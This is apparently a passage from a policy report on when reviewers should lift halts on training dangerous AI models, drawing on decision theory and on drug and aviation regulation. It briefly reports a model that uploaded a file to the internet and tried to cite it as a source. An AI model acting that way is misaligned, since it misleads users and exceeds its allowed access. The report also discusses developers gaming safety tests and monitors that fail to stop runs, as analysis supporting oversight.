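Suppose a developer retests a dangerous model until it passes, and reports only the pass. If the model passes 20 per cent of the time, it has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts and an 89 per cent chance in ten. A safe model would almost certainly pass at least once in five. So if the reviewer knows there were five attempts, but not how many failed, the pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 4.5. If the reviewer learns that the first four attempts failed, the ratio for all five results is about one in 900, which is very strong evidence that the model is dangerous.

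The best correction is a complete record, in which the developer registers each test and its scoring rule in advance and then reports every result. In September, OpenAI recommended keeping transcripts of what its agents do in write-once storage, which nobody can edit later. Storing test results the same way would make it harder to lose a record of a failed test.

With a complete record, the reviewer doesn't need to limit the number of applications, because failures count against the developer. Suppose 1,000 halted models come up for review and 300 of them are dangerous. If the reviewer lifts a halt only when the probability that a model is dangerous is at or below 5.7 per cent, at most six dangerous models can resume training for every 100 safe ones. Even if all 700 safe models resume, at most 42 dangerous ones will, or 14 per cent of the dangerous models. This limit holds however often developers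 apply, as long as the tests are as good as the reviewer thinks. If developers could hide their failures, nearly every dangerous model would eventually resume training.

When the record is incomplete, the reviewer can assume the developer made as many attempts as time allowed, or use a harder test. To keep a dangerous model's chance of passing at least once in five attempts at 20 per cent, the test would have to pass only about 4 per cent of dangerous models on each attempt. A test that strict would probably fail more safe models too.

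Correcting for repeated attempts is harder when the developer changes the model between them. The new version warrants a new test, but if the developer used the failed test as a guide, the model may have learned to pass that test and little else. Outside testers can reduce this problem by keeping some of their tasks secret.

Developers can also choose which incidents to disclose, and when. On 16 September, OpenAI published six previously unreported incidents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. In one, from October 2025, a model couldn't find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite it as a source. Outsiders who assessed OpenAI's models the following spring would not have known about this incident. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had also disclosed incidents months late. OpenAI's new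 framework should make disclosure faster, but the company's senior safety staff still decide which reports need further investigation. Its head of alignment research, Kai Chen, said that decisions about AI need "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine".

Outside testing doesn't remove the problem if the company controls publication. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR understood that OpenAI was checking only for confidential material, and says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A contract that always let the tester publish its overall verdict would make a favourable report more convincing, because readers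 would know that an unfavourable one could also have been published.

Rules about what a developer must report are probably safer than relying on a sceptical reviewer to discount the results by the right amount. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes an experiment in which some participants played researchers, who could select their samples to win approval, and others played evaluators, who judged the results. The researchers exploited their position much as theory predicted. The evaluators departed significantly from the theory, and the researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample.

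### What happens when the applicant controls the research

Even a developer that reports everything can choose when to stop testing. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models an applicant that pays for research, publishes every result, and gains from approval whether the product is good or bad. The evaluator benefits from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. As evidence gradually builds up, the applicant continues until the results are good enough to win approval or bad enough that further research isn't worth the cost.

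They first suppose that the applicant can make only one request, which the evaluator must accept or reject. The applicant then stops gathering evidence as soon as the evaluator would approve. A developer would stop testing when the probability that the model was dangerous fell to 5.7 per cent, even though another week of tests might have shown that it was dangerous.

If testing were free, this would produce the worst case among the 1,000 halted models, in which all 700 safe models and 42 dangerous ones resume. With H at $30 billion and R at $500 billion, the 42 mistakes would cost $21 trillion. Keeping all 1,000 halts would also cost $21 trillion, because 700 safe models would stay halted. The reviewer would be no better off than without the tests, and the developers would get all the benefit.

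A reviewer who can keep asking for more evidence will demand more than the break-even amount, since somebody else pays for it. Developers who expect this give up sooner on models with poor early results, including some safe ones. Henry and Ottaviani find that the evaluator does better by committing in advance to a standard above the break-even amount but below what it would otherwise demand. Applicants also prefer this to open-ended demands, because they know what they have to achieve.

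The reviewer may do better to announce a bar somewhat stricter than the break-even probability, because developers will then keep testing past the point where the reviewer is indifferent between lifting the halt and keeping it. Once the evidence is in, the break-even probability is still the right threshold for the decision. The reviewer therefore has to keep to the announced bar when a developer's evidence only just meets the break-even level, and also when a model passes and it is tempting to ask for one more test.

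Henry and Ottaviani also give a reason not to be too strict. When research or delay is expensive, applicants give up too early under every arrangement they study, and society can be better off if the applicant has more control, partly because the evaluator in their model ignores the cost of research and the applicant's own benefit. For a halted AI model, this result probably applies where R is modest. If R is $500 billion, $1 billion of extra testing is worth paying for even if it makes a wrongful resumption only slightly less likely.

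The model leaves out some of the developer's advantages. Both sides start with the same beliefs, whereas a real developer usually knows more about its AI system than the reviewer does. In the model, the applicant also can't fake or hide results. Henry and Ottaviani note that the applicant could keep results private at first without changing the outcome, as long as it could later prove what it had found and the evaluator could see how long the research had lasted. A reviewer who knows that testing took ten weeks but receives only six weeks of results can assume the rest were bad. Reviewers should therefore ask for the dates and computing logs of every test, as well as the scores.

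### Who should have to prove what

"Burden of proof" can mean the duty to produce evidence, or the risk of losing if the evidence is inconclusive. The break-even rule determines who bears that risk. If the initial probability of danger is 30 per cent and the bar is 5.7 per cent, the halt continues until the developer produces good evidence of safety. If the initial probability is 3 per cent, the halt should end unless somebody produces evidence against the model. A separate presumption in favour of safety or innovation is unnecessary and would count the same consideration twice.

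The duty to produce evidence should fall mainly on the developer, because it has the model, the records and the staff who know how the training worked. OpenAI accepts this in *People must remain in control of the future*, its November proposal for industry-wide limits. But a developer could meet that duty with evidence that doesn't convince anyone else. To set the limits, OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. InfoCom reports that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, and that OpenAI's chief scientist admits perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

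Amodei's proposals of the same day separate the two jobs more clearly. Companies would assess the risks before training, while government bodies or licensed third parties would run compulsory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The authorities could block training if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching progress on safeguards. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some safety experts think the plan would still not stop the most dangerous advances.

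Under Amodei's plan, companies would also remain liable for harm even if they followed all the rules. This would change the central incentive in Henry and Ottaviani's model, where the applicant gains as much from approval of a bad product as of a good one. A developer that expects to pay for the damage has less reason to seek approval for an AI model of doubtful safety. Liability is a weaker deterrent against the largest catastrophes, because no company could pay for them and there might be nobody left to sue.

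A heavy burden of proof can also keep safe work halted because the evidence is expensive. This is hardest on small developers and could leave frontier training to the few companies that can afford a full safety case. A public body could pay for some of the tests, or run them itself, without lowering the standard of evidence. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, cheaper research makes applicants less likely to give up early, so public support should also reduce wrongful halts.

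The authority that imposes a halt should disclose the test behind its finding, its estimate of the danger and the evidence that would change its mind, though it need not prove that the model is dangerous. If disclosing some details would help attackers, it could show those details to a cleared outside tester instead. A developer that receives only verbal evidence, as Anthropic said it did over Fable 5, can't check the original test for errors or have anyone repeat it.

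## When is it better to wait, or to resume in stages?

So far this report has assumed that a reviewer can only lift a halt or keep it until the next review. Real reviewers can also order another test or let part of the work resume. Either option can be better than fully lifting the halt or simply keeping it, because the reviewer will know more later and nobody can reverse a catastrophe.

### The value of deciding later

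Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea using the example of wilderness. A planner who develops the land can't restore it, but one who leaves it alone can still develop it next year, when people may know more about what it is worth. A planner who ignores the chance of learning more will therefore develop too readily. This holds even for a planner who is indifferent to risk.

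Suppose a halted AI model would bring benefits worth $200 billion if it is safe and cause an expected loss of $500 billion if it is dangerous, and the reviewer puts the chance of danger at 20 per cent. If the reviewer must either resume now or never resume, resuming has an expected loss of 0.2 × $500 billion, or $100 billion. Never resuming has an expected loss of 0.8 × $200 billion, or $160 billion, in forgone benefits, so the reviewer should resume.

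Suppose an investigation will show in three months whether the model is dangerous, and that waiting costs $30 billion if it is safe. With a 0.8 probability that the model is safe, the expected loss from waiting is 0.8 × 30, or $24 billion. The option to decide later is therefore worth $100 billion minus $24 billion, or $76 billion. A less reliable investigation that passed 90 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of dangerous ones would still be useful, with an expected loss of about $58 billion.

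The break-even rule already accounts for much of this value, because R includes only the harm that a longer halt would prevent, and a halt prevents harm mainly by giving people time to learn or build safeguards.

Option value can also favour resuming, because some of the losses from a halt are permanent too. According to OECD guidance on cost–benefit analysis, the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the damage it prevents. Winter and Bullock (2026) use similar reasoning in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to build up expertise, legal powers and access to information now, but to avoid overregulating AI in the short term, because regulatory regimes are hard to change. Their argument is stronger against a permanent licensing law than against a three-month halt on one model, but it does apply to a halt with no realistic way out, since that would remove the option to resume.

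Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting also assumes that information arrives with time, whatever the planner does, as Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value*. Reviewers can learn a lot during a halt by testing the existing version of the AI model or waiting for researchers to develop better methods. But as critics of pauses point out, waiting doesn't show how a larger version would behave.

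### Is another test worth the delay?

In the earlier worked example, delay costs $10 billion a month if the model is safe, and R is $500 billion. Suppose the next review, in three months, will settle whether the model is dangerous. Until then, the reviewer can order a one-month test with the same pass rates as before and lift the halt early if the model passes.

For a safe model, the test costs $10 billion in delay. There is also a 10 per cent chance that the model fails and has to wait another two months, which adds $2 billion on average. For a dangerous model, the test cuts the expected loss from $500 billion to $100 billion, because only a fifth of dangerous models pass. If the chance of danger is 4 per cent, the choices compare like this:

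| Choice | Calculation, in billions | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Lift the halt now** | 0.04 × 500 | $20 billion |
| **Test for a month, and lift if the model passes** | 0.96 × 12 + 0.04 × 100 | $15.5 billion |
| **Keep the halt for three months** | 0.96 × 30 | $28.8 billion |

A reviewer who could only keep or lift the halt should lift it, because 4 per cent is below the break-even probability of 5.7 per cent. But when the test is available, lifting the halt before running it is a mistake.

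The same calculation gives the range of probabilities in which a test is worthwhile:

| Length of test | Lift now if danger is below | Test if danger is between | Keep until the review if danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **About a week** | 1.3% | 1.3% and 20% | 20% |
| **One month** | 2.9% | 2.9% and 15% | 15% |
| **Two months** | 5.0% | 5.0% and 8.3% | 8.3% |

Below the range, the test would prevent too little harm to justify the delay, and above it, the model would still be too likely to be dangerous even if it passed once. A faster test widens the range at both ends, so developers and regulators can reduce both kinds of mistake by preparing tests before they need them. The test must also be accurate enough, since a one-month test that passed 70 per cent of dangerous models would never be worth ordering in this example.

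Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that option value can't exceed the value of the information itself. At a 4 per cent chance of danger, lifting the halt has an expected loss of $20 billion, and even a perfect test could save at most that amount. No test is then worth more than about two months of delay.

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for deciding when to stop testing, for uses such as inspecting military supplies. After each result, the tester updates the likelihood ratio for all the evidence so far. The tester accepts one conclusion if the ratio rises above an upper limit, accepts the other if it falls below a lower limit, and keeps testing if it stays between them. For a halt on training, the three possible outcomes are lifting it, keeping it or testing more.

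Suppose the reviewer starts with a 30 per cent estimate of the chance of danger, lifts the halt if this estimate falls to 5.7 per cent, and stops testing if it rises to 80 per cent. With the usual pass rates, two passes in a row end the halt and two failures in a row end the testing. A pass and a failure lead to a third test. This procedure lifts the halt on about 97 per cent of safe models and 5 per cent of dangerous ones, and averages about two and a half tests. A plan that fixed the number of tests in advance would need four or five for similar accuracy.

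Wald's method lets the tester stop as soon as the results are good enough, but the tester must count every failure, unlike a developer who retests until its model passes. The method also needs independent tests, so it doesn't help if they all miss the same problem.

### How fast to go while learning

The best choice may be to proceed slowly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can replace an old technology with a new one, sector by sector. The new technology grows faster, but it may turn out to have seriously harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back.

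In the model, each year without a disaster is mild evidence that there won't be one. The numerical example starts with a 20 per cent chance that the technology is harmful, and if it is, the harm takes an average of 20 years to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that it is harmful has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology first where it would do least damage, and to expand its use faster as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

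In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. First, the harm is proportional to the technology's power, so faster growth also means a worse disaster. Second, when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses only a small share of them. This result holds only if the potential harm exceeds what the technology produces. Where the harm is smaller, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

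The decades of delay in Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model would be a poor guide to how long an AI halt should last. The 20-year figure is an assumption, and people can deliberately test a halted AI system instead of waiting to see whether a disaster happens. The economic model also concerns adoption, whereas a halt stops training. More important, it assumes that people learn at the same rate however widely they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that if early use taught people more, experiments in a few sectors might be worthwhile.

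*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. Some information arrives as time passes and some only as the technology grows. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may gain more than society if the technology is good or suffer less if it is harmful.

They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may go by each date and changes as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level to which it would scale the technology itself, given what it knows. A halt is then a period in which the cap stays the same.

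This rule gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows and however much its interests differ from society's within the model. To see roughly why, suppose the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't. The regulator can't do better than the path it would choose itself, and the cap prevents the firm from going beyond that. If the firm knows more, it may stay below the cap because it has bad news or wants to keep its options open. Its caution also benefits society, because the firm is never more worried about the harm than society would be with the same information. A tax could sometimes do better on average, but the regulator would need to know more about the firm to set it.

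Among the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through, at least when there is a finite number of technology levels. By contrast, in Henry and Ottaviani's model, where the applicant decides how much evidence to produce, a reviewer does better by committing to a bar and resisting the temptation to change it. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator learns only from the technology's scale and the time that has passed, so their result about the speed limit doesn't cover a developer that can choose which tests to run.

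### What a month's pause buys

Neither model includes safety research as something a developer can choose to do more of. Gan does include it, in a model of the same 18-month period of rapid progress as the AI Futures Project's 75 per cent estimate. The danger at any moment is

(*h* + *k* × pace) × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the monthly danger of operating the current model, and *k* is the danger of each unit of progress towards a stronger one. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. A halt stops progress and so removes the second danger while it lasts, but the current model remains dangerous. Slowing down without learning anything about safety increases the total danger, because the developer takes all the same steps and operates each model for longer.

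Gan adds up the danger over the whole period. If the total is *A*, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*A*), so a 75 per cent chance corresponds to a total of 1.386. If a month of safety research removes a fraction *g* of the danger still ahead, and the current model adds danger *w* while the developer waits, a month's pause reduces the total by about

*g* × *A* − *w*

At the start of the period, *g* is about 0.086 and *w* is only 0.002. A month's pause then saves 0.117, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 per cent. The benefit shrinks as development proceeds and becomes negative after month 15.9 of 18, when the current model is already very dangerous and a pause can do little to reduce future danger. If the developer moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety during the pause, pausing helps until month 16.7.

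Someone who thinks 75 per cent is far too high can use the same formula. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent and every source of danger shrinks in proportion, pausing is useful over the same months, but the first month lowers the risk only from 5 to about 4.6 per cent. If a catastrophe costs $10 trillion, as in the worked example, that reduction is worth about $40 billion, still more than the $10 billion lost to a month's delay. Most of this depends on *g*, which nobody has measured.

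### Learn, then replay

Gan's main proposal is that a developer spend a year using all its computing power for safety research. The developer then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late. Because computing power has kept growing, capability research needs only an eighth of it, and the rest goes to more safety research. Customers get nothing for 30 months, until development is complete.

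The plan leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of services. The loss is this small, despite 30 months without service, because computing power and model quality grow so fast in the scenario that most of the five-year value comes near the end. Over the first two years alone, customers lose all of the value. If development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, they would lose 43 per cent of the five-year value.

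The two risk figures are also based on different estimates of how productive safety research is. The 75 per cent figure uses Gan's central estimate, whereas the 8 per cent figure is based on 69 per cent of that productivity. At the central estimate, the plan would leave a risk of 2 per cent.

Gan chose 69 per cent because it is the lowest productivity at which this plan both keeps the danger to about 1.6 per cent a month or less for each of three companies and delays no advance by more than a year. Below 57 per cent, no plan can do both. Gan doesn't know whether any plan can do both between those two figures. A regulator with better evidence about safety research could keep the same limits with less loss to customers. If it could rule out productivity below the central estimate, the developer could spend seven and a half months on safety research instead of twelve and keep serving customers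 during the replay. Customers would then lose about 4 per cent of their five-year value, and the risk of catastrophe would again be up to 8 per cent.

Most of the important inputs are judgments:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| **Length of the period at full speed** | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| **Risk at full speed** | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
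| **Risk under a strict limit on danger** | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| **Longest acceptable delay** | 12 months | AI Futures Project's judgment of how long a rival would need to catch up |
| **Later danger removed by a month of safety research** | 8.3% | Gan's calculation, treating the fall from 75 to 40% as the effect of a year's pause |
| **Split between the two kinds of danger** | Half each at full speed | Gan's illustration |

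Gan repeated the analysis with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 per cent, and the 57 and 69 per cent limits didn't change. But the limit on monthly danger became stricter in proportion, so these results don't show that a lower risk would justify the same one-year delay.

The case for learning first also requires that early safety research still applies to later models. If half of it becomes useless by the end, and stronger models make safety research three times as productive, the best time to start a one-year pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2. Waiting until then lowers the risk only modestly, from 30 per cent with an immediate pause to 27 per cent.

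A developer could instead do safety research without delaying development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers taking the computing power for this research from customers, mostly in the early months. If customers give up 11.5 per cent of the value of their services during the period, the risk falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent for someone whose initial estimate is lower. This reduces risk by less than learning first does, but it doesn't reduce the developer's lead.

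### Resuming in stages

A reviewer can apply the same ideas to a single halt by letting the work resume in stages. Each stage then has its own H and R. The figures below are invented, but they add up to the $30 billion and $500 billion of the worked example:

| Stage | H | R | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small runs, with close monitoring and automatic stops** | $3 billion | $10 billion | 23% |
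| **Larger runs, with the same protections** | $12 billion | $80 billion | 13% |
| **Full training, with ordinary monitoring** | $15 billion | $410 billion | 3.5% |
| **Everything at once** | $30 billion | $500 billion | 5.7% |

R is low in the first stage because a small run adds little capability, the monitors are likely to catch trouble, and an automatic stop leaves less time for harm. Reviewers can therefore allow that stage on much weaker evidence. The last stage requires stronger evidence than resuming everything at once would, because the earlier stages have already supplied half the benefit but most of the danger is still to come.

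If the chance of danger is 10 per cent, a reviewer who must choose between keeping the halt and resuming training in full should keep the halt, with an expected loss of $27 billion. Allowing the first two stages reduces the expected loss to $22.5 billion. These stages may also provide evidence about the last stage. If a safe model would get through them without trouble 90 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 20 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance of danger from 10 to 2.4 per cent, which is low enough for full training to begin.

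That evidence is much weaker if the danger appears only at full scale. If 70 per cent of dangerous models would also behave well in the smaller runs, a clean result lowers the chance of danger only to 8 per cent, and the reviewer should stay at the second stage. OpenAI's smaller runs before the August restart, for example, didn't establish how the later GPT-6.1 Astra would behave.

The protections lower R only if they work, and OpenAI's affected run in September didn't stop automatically as expected. A developer should therefore test an automatic stop before a reviewer counts it as a protection, preferably without telling the staff who run the training. The reviewer should also tie each stage to evidence instead of a date, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit. Under a monthly timetable, training of a dangerous model would move to the next stage even if nobody had learned anything new.

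### Should lifting a halt require more than imposing one?

With the same H and R, the break-even probability is the same whether training is running or stopped. If it is 5.7 per cent, the reviewer should stop training when the estimated probability of danger is above that figure and restart it when the estimate is below. Lifting a halt will usually still take more evidence than avoiding one, because the finding that led to the halt has already raised the estimate. A reviewer whose estimate rose from 3 to 30 per cent after a failed test needs strong new evidence to bring it back below 5.7 per cent. Lowering the threshold as well because of the failed test would count that test twice.

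Switching costs are a better reason for having two bars. Suppose each stop or restart costs $5 billion in lost work and staff time. The reviewer should then stop training only if the chance of danger is above 6.6 per cent, and restart it only if the chance is below 4.7 per cent. Between those figures, the reviewer should leave things as they are, since a small change in the evidence could soon reverse the decision. The gap is narrow because $5 billion is small compared with R. It would be even narrower if each decision lasted for several review periods, which would spread the cost.

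The bar for a very short stop can be far lower. Stopping for a day costs about $0.3 billion in the worked example. If a day's investigation would show whether an alarm is real, and ignoring a real one has an expected loss of $500 billion, the stop is worthwhile even if only one alarm in 1,500 is real. That supports OpenAI's rule of pausing when staff can't quickly show that an alarm is false. But the low bar applies only to the first day. If the investigation is inconclusive, the reviewer should use the higher bar to decide whether to impose a halt of weeks or months.

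Ten false alarms a month would waste a third of the month's training time, even if each one stopped all training for only a day. Developers can reduce this loss by stopping only the affected run, or by pausing right after saving their progress.

Lifting a halt can also be harder to undo than imposing one, because somebody may steal the stronger model that results. The reviewer should include that risk in the estimate of R, and the risk that a halt becomes permanent in the estimate of H. These changes will then adjust the bar by the right amount.

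### Stored-up computing power and models already in use

Barnett expected capabilities to jump at the end of a pause, partly because chips would keep improving. Gan finds that the extra computing power could reduce the danger, because the developer would spend less time operating each dangerous intermediate model. Gan also finds that even if safety research achieved nothing, a year's pause at the start would lower the risk of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, while a pause that began after month 12.8 would raise it.

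This result is fragile because it assumes that moving to a stronger model is equally dangerous at any speed. Rushed training would presumably leave less time to test each version, and Gan accepts that faster progress could then add risk. The replay plan avoids the problem by giving capability research only enough computing power to keep its original pace. A reviewer could attach the same condition to any long halt by limiting the computing power for capability research after the restart. The developer could not then make up lost time, so H would be higher.

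Halting training doesn't affect models already in use, which is a reason for a broader stop like OpenAI's in September. But withdrawing a model also takes it away from the people studying it, so it may be better to keep it running for safety research under tight restrictions and stop its other uses.

How much a pause helps depends on what people do with the time. Gan tested several rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. A year's pause in which the freed computing power went to safety research lowered the risk of catastrophe by 21 to 68 percentage points. If customers got all the computing power instead, the reduction was only 6 to 17 points. A strict monthly limit on danger did well when safety research was productive, but when it was only a quarter as productive as Gan's central estimate, the limit raised the risk by more than 20 points. Staying within the limit slowed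 development so much that the developer spent years operating dangerous models.

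## How have medicine, aviation and nuclear power handled the same choice?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can make the same two mistakes when it reviews a new drug. Approving a drug that doesn't work makes patients suffer side effects for nothing, which is like wrongly resuming dangerous training, while rejecting a drug that works leaves patients ill, which is like wrongly halting safe training. Aviation and nuclear regulators make even more similar decisions, because they ground aircraft or shut down reactors and later have to decide whether to let them operate again.

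### Calculating the bar for a new drug

Companies usually test a drug by comparing patients who receive it with patients who receive a placebo or an existing treatment. By convention, a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing the test, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated what that chance should be to minimise harm to patients.

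They measure both mistakes in lost health, on a scale from 0 for no loss to 1 for death. If *N* people have the disease, approving a useless drug costs *N* × *c*₁, where *c*₁ is the average harm from side effects. Rejecting a drug that works costs *N* × *c*₂, where *c*₂ is the severity of the disease:

*c*₂ = (deaths + years lived with disability)/(deaths + people with the disease)

The severities come from American data for 2010. The value of *c*₁ is 0.07 for every drug, and comes from applying the same formula to the adverse effects of medical treatment in general.

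The trial itself also does some harm. If the drug is useless, the participants who take it risk side effects, and if it works, each extra participant slightly delays its arrival for everyone else. Starting from a 50 per cent chance that the drug works, Montazerhodjat and Lo find the trial size and pass mark that minimise the total expected harm. The last column of the table converts their severities into a break-even probability, *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂):

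| Disease | Severity | Patients in each group | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Approve if the chance that the drug works is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pancreatic cancer** | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 9% |
| **Cirrhosis of the liver** | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 13% |
| **Hypertensive heart disease** | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% | 21% |
| **Ischaemic heart disease** | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% | 37% |
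| **Prostate cancer** | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 58% |

On these figures, the usual 2.5 per cent threshold is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer. The journal version, by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), gives similar ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated that a 2.5 per cent test passing 90 per cent of working drugs would be best only for a disease with a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients. Such a disease would be milder than any of the 25 they studied.

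The error rate is a poor measure of how cautious a test is, though, because a larger trial gives fewer wrong results of both kinds. The prostate cancer trial is more than twice the size of the pancreatic cancer one. With 2,414 patients in each group, the best error rate would be about 1.5 per cent even if both mistakes were equally bad, so most of the apparent strictness comes from the size of the trial. The last column is a better measure of how strong the evidence must be.

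The result for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on the inputs. If the drug starts with a 60 per cent chance of working instead of 50, the best error rate rises from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent. The method also treats every working drug as a cure, counting the disease's whole severity as the loss from rejecting a drug, although the trials look for only a small improvement. If a working drug removed a tenth of the burden, wrongly approving a drug and wrongly rejecting one would be about equally bad, and the FDA should require at least a 50 per cent chance that the drug works, instead of 9 per cent.

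The FDA has become more open to methods that start from a prior probability, but it has not given up the fixed error rate. According to a blog post, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the first approach in the agency's draft guidance calibrates these methods to the chance of passing a useless drug. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that companies that want this flexibility also face a higher bar when justifying the design in advance.

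An AI reviewer could use Montazerhodjat and Lo's method, since it is the break-even rule with different losses, but would have much worse data. Trials with thousands of patients let statisticians calculate how often a useless drug will pass, whereas testers have very few AI models that they know to be dangerous. The harm a bad drug can do is also limited by the number of patients who take it. If the FDA wrongly rejects a drug, a competitor may still help patients by selling a similar one, whereas a rival that takes the place of a halted AI developer may create a new danger.

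### Natalizumab

In November 2004 the FDA approved natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, based on one-year results from two trials. Three patients who took it in trials then developed a rare brain infection called PML, and two of them died, according to *Anti-Integrin Therapy for Multiple Sclerosis*. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in February 2005.

Patients went without natalizumab for about 16 months. *Disease-modifying agents in multiple sclerosis* reports that trial patients who took it had significantly better control of relapses and disability after two years. Older treatments such as interferon were still available, so patients lost only the added benefit of natalizumab over those treatments. This loss would have been largest for people with aggressive MS or a poor response to the older drugs. A halt can also leave some patients worse off than if they had never started the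 drug, because stopping it can lead to a severe rebound, the subject of *Catastrophic outcome of patients with a rebound after Natalizumab treatment discontinuation*.

Before the drug returned in June 2006, investigators reviewed every patient who had taken it in a trial, and an FDA advisory committee weighed the risk of PML against the benefits. An early estimate of the risk was about 1 in 1,000, but it was based on only three cases, so the true rate could plausibly have been as low as 1 in 5,000 or as high as nearly 3 in 1,000.

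The FDA allowed natalizumab back for relapsing MS, provided patients took no other MS drugs with it. The other conditions were a prominent warning on the label and a compulsory programme, called TOUCH, that informs doctors and patients about the risk (*Immunological Aspects of Approved MS Therapeutics*).

By March 2016, 638 patients had developed PML, or 4.15 per 1,000 treated. *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab* gives a survival rate of about 70 to 75 per cent, which implies between 160 and 190 deaths. The risk was about four times the early estimate, at least partly because it rises with time on the drug, and in 2006 nobody had taken it for very long.

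Even so, the return was probably not a mistake. Wider use gave doctors enough cases to work out who was in danger. Patients without antibodies to the virus that causes PML have a risk below 0.1 in 1,000, while those with antibodies, past use of immune-suppressing drugs and more than two years of treatment have a risk of up to 23 in 1,000. Doctors can now steer the second group towards other drugs. They could not have learned who was in danger if natalizumab had stayed off the market, although they might have learned it sooner with better reporting. *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* criticizes the lack of any requirement for doctors to send the company their patients' antibody results, or even to do the test.

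Natalizumab's restricted return produced evidence, much as resuming AI training in stages would. It also shows why a reviewer should ask how long a period the evidence covers, since a model that behaves well for two weeks may not do so for six months. PML affected one patient at a time, so doctors could count cases and tighten the rules while the total was still small. An AI reviewer could do the same with contained incidents, but not with a permanent loss of control.

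### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) quickly found that the aircraft had an unsafe fault, but let it keep flying and ordered pilots to follow a revised emergency procedure. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after satellite data and wreckage suggested that the two crashes had a common cause.

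The cause was largely software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft climbing at too steep an angle. In both crashes one sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, further than the pilots could correct. According to the FAA (2020), Boeing rewrote the software to compare two sensors, act only once each time the angle became too steep, and leave the pilots enough control to recover. Boeing also revised or added eight emergency procedures and proposed new pilot training.

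The FAA's review with Boeing went beyond the fault that had caused the crashes. It found another, extremely unlikely failure in the flight computers that could have produced false commands and required pilots to react quickly, so Boeing added a monitor to shut those commands down. The FAA's interim fix after the first crash had relied on pilots reacting quickly. The FAA now required that safe flight not depend on how fast the crew carried out a procedure.

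More than 40 FAA staff spent over 60,000 hours on the review of the 737 MAX. They did about 50 hours of flight and simulator tests and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's, so Boeing supplied nearly all the test data. To compensate, the FAA made every decision itself about whether the MCAS changes met its rules, instead of delegating some to Boeing. It also asked a board of experts who had played no part in the original approval to check the fixes. This approach could work for AI, where the developer will also run most of the tests, but it requires a regulator with a large technical staff.

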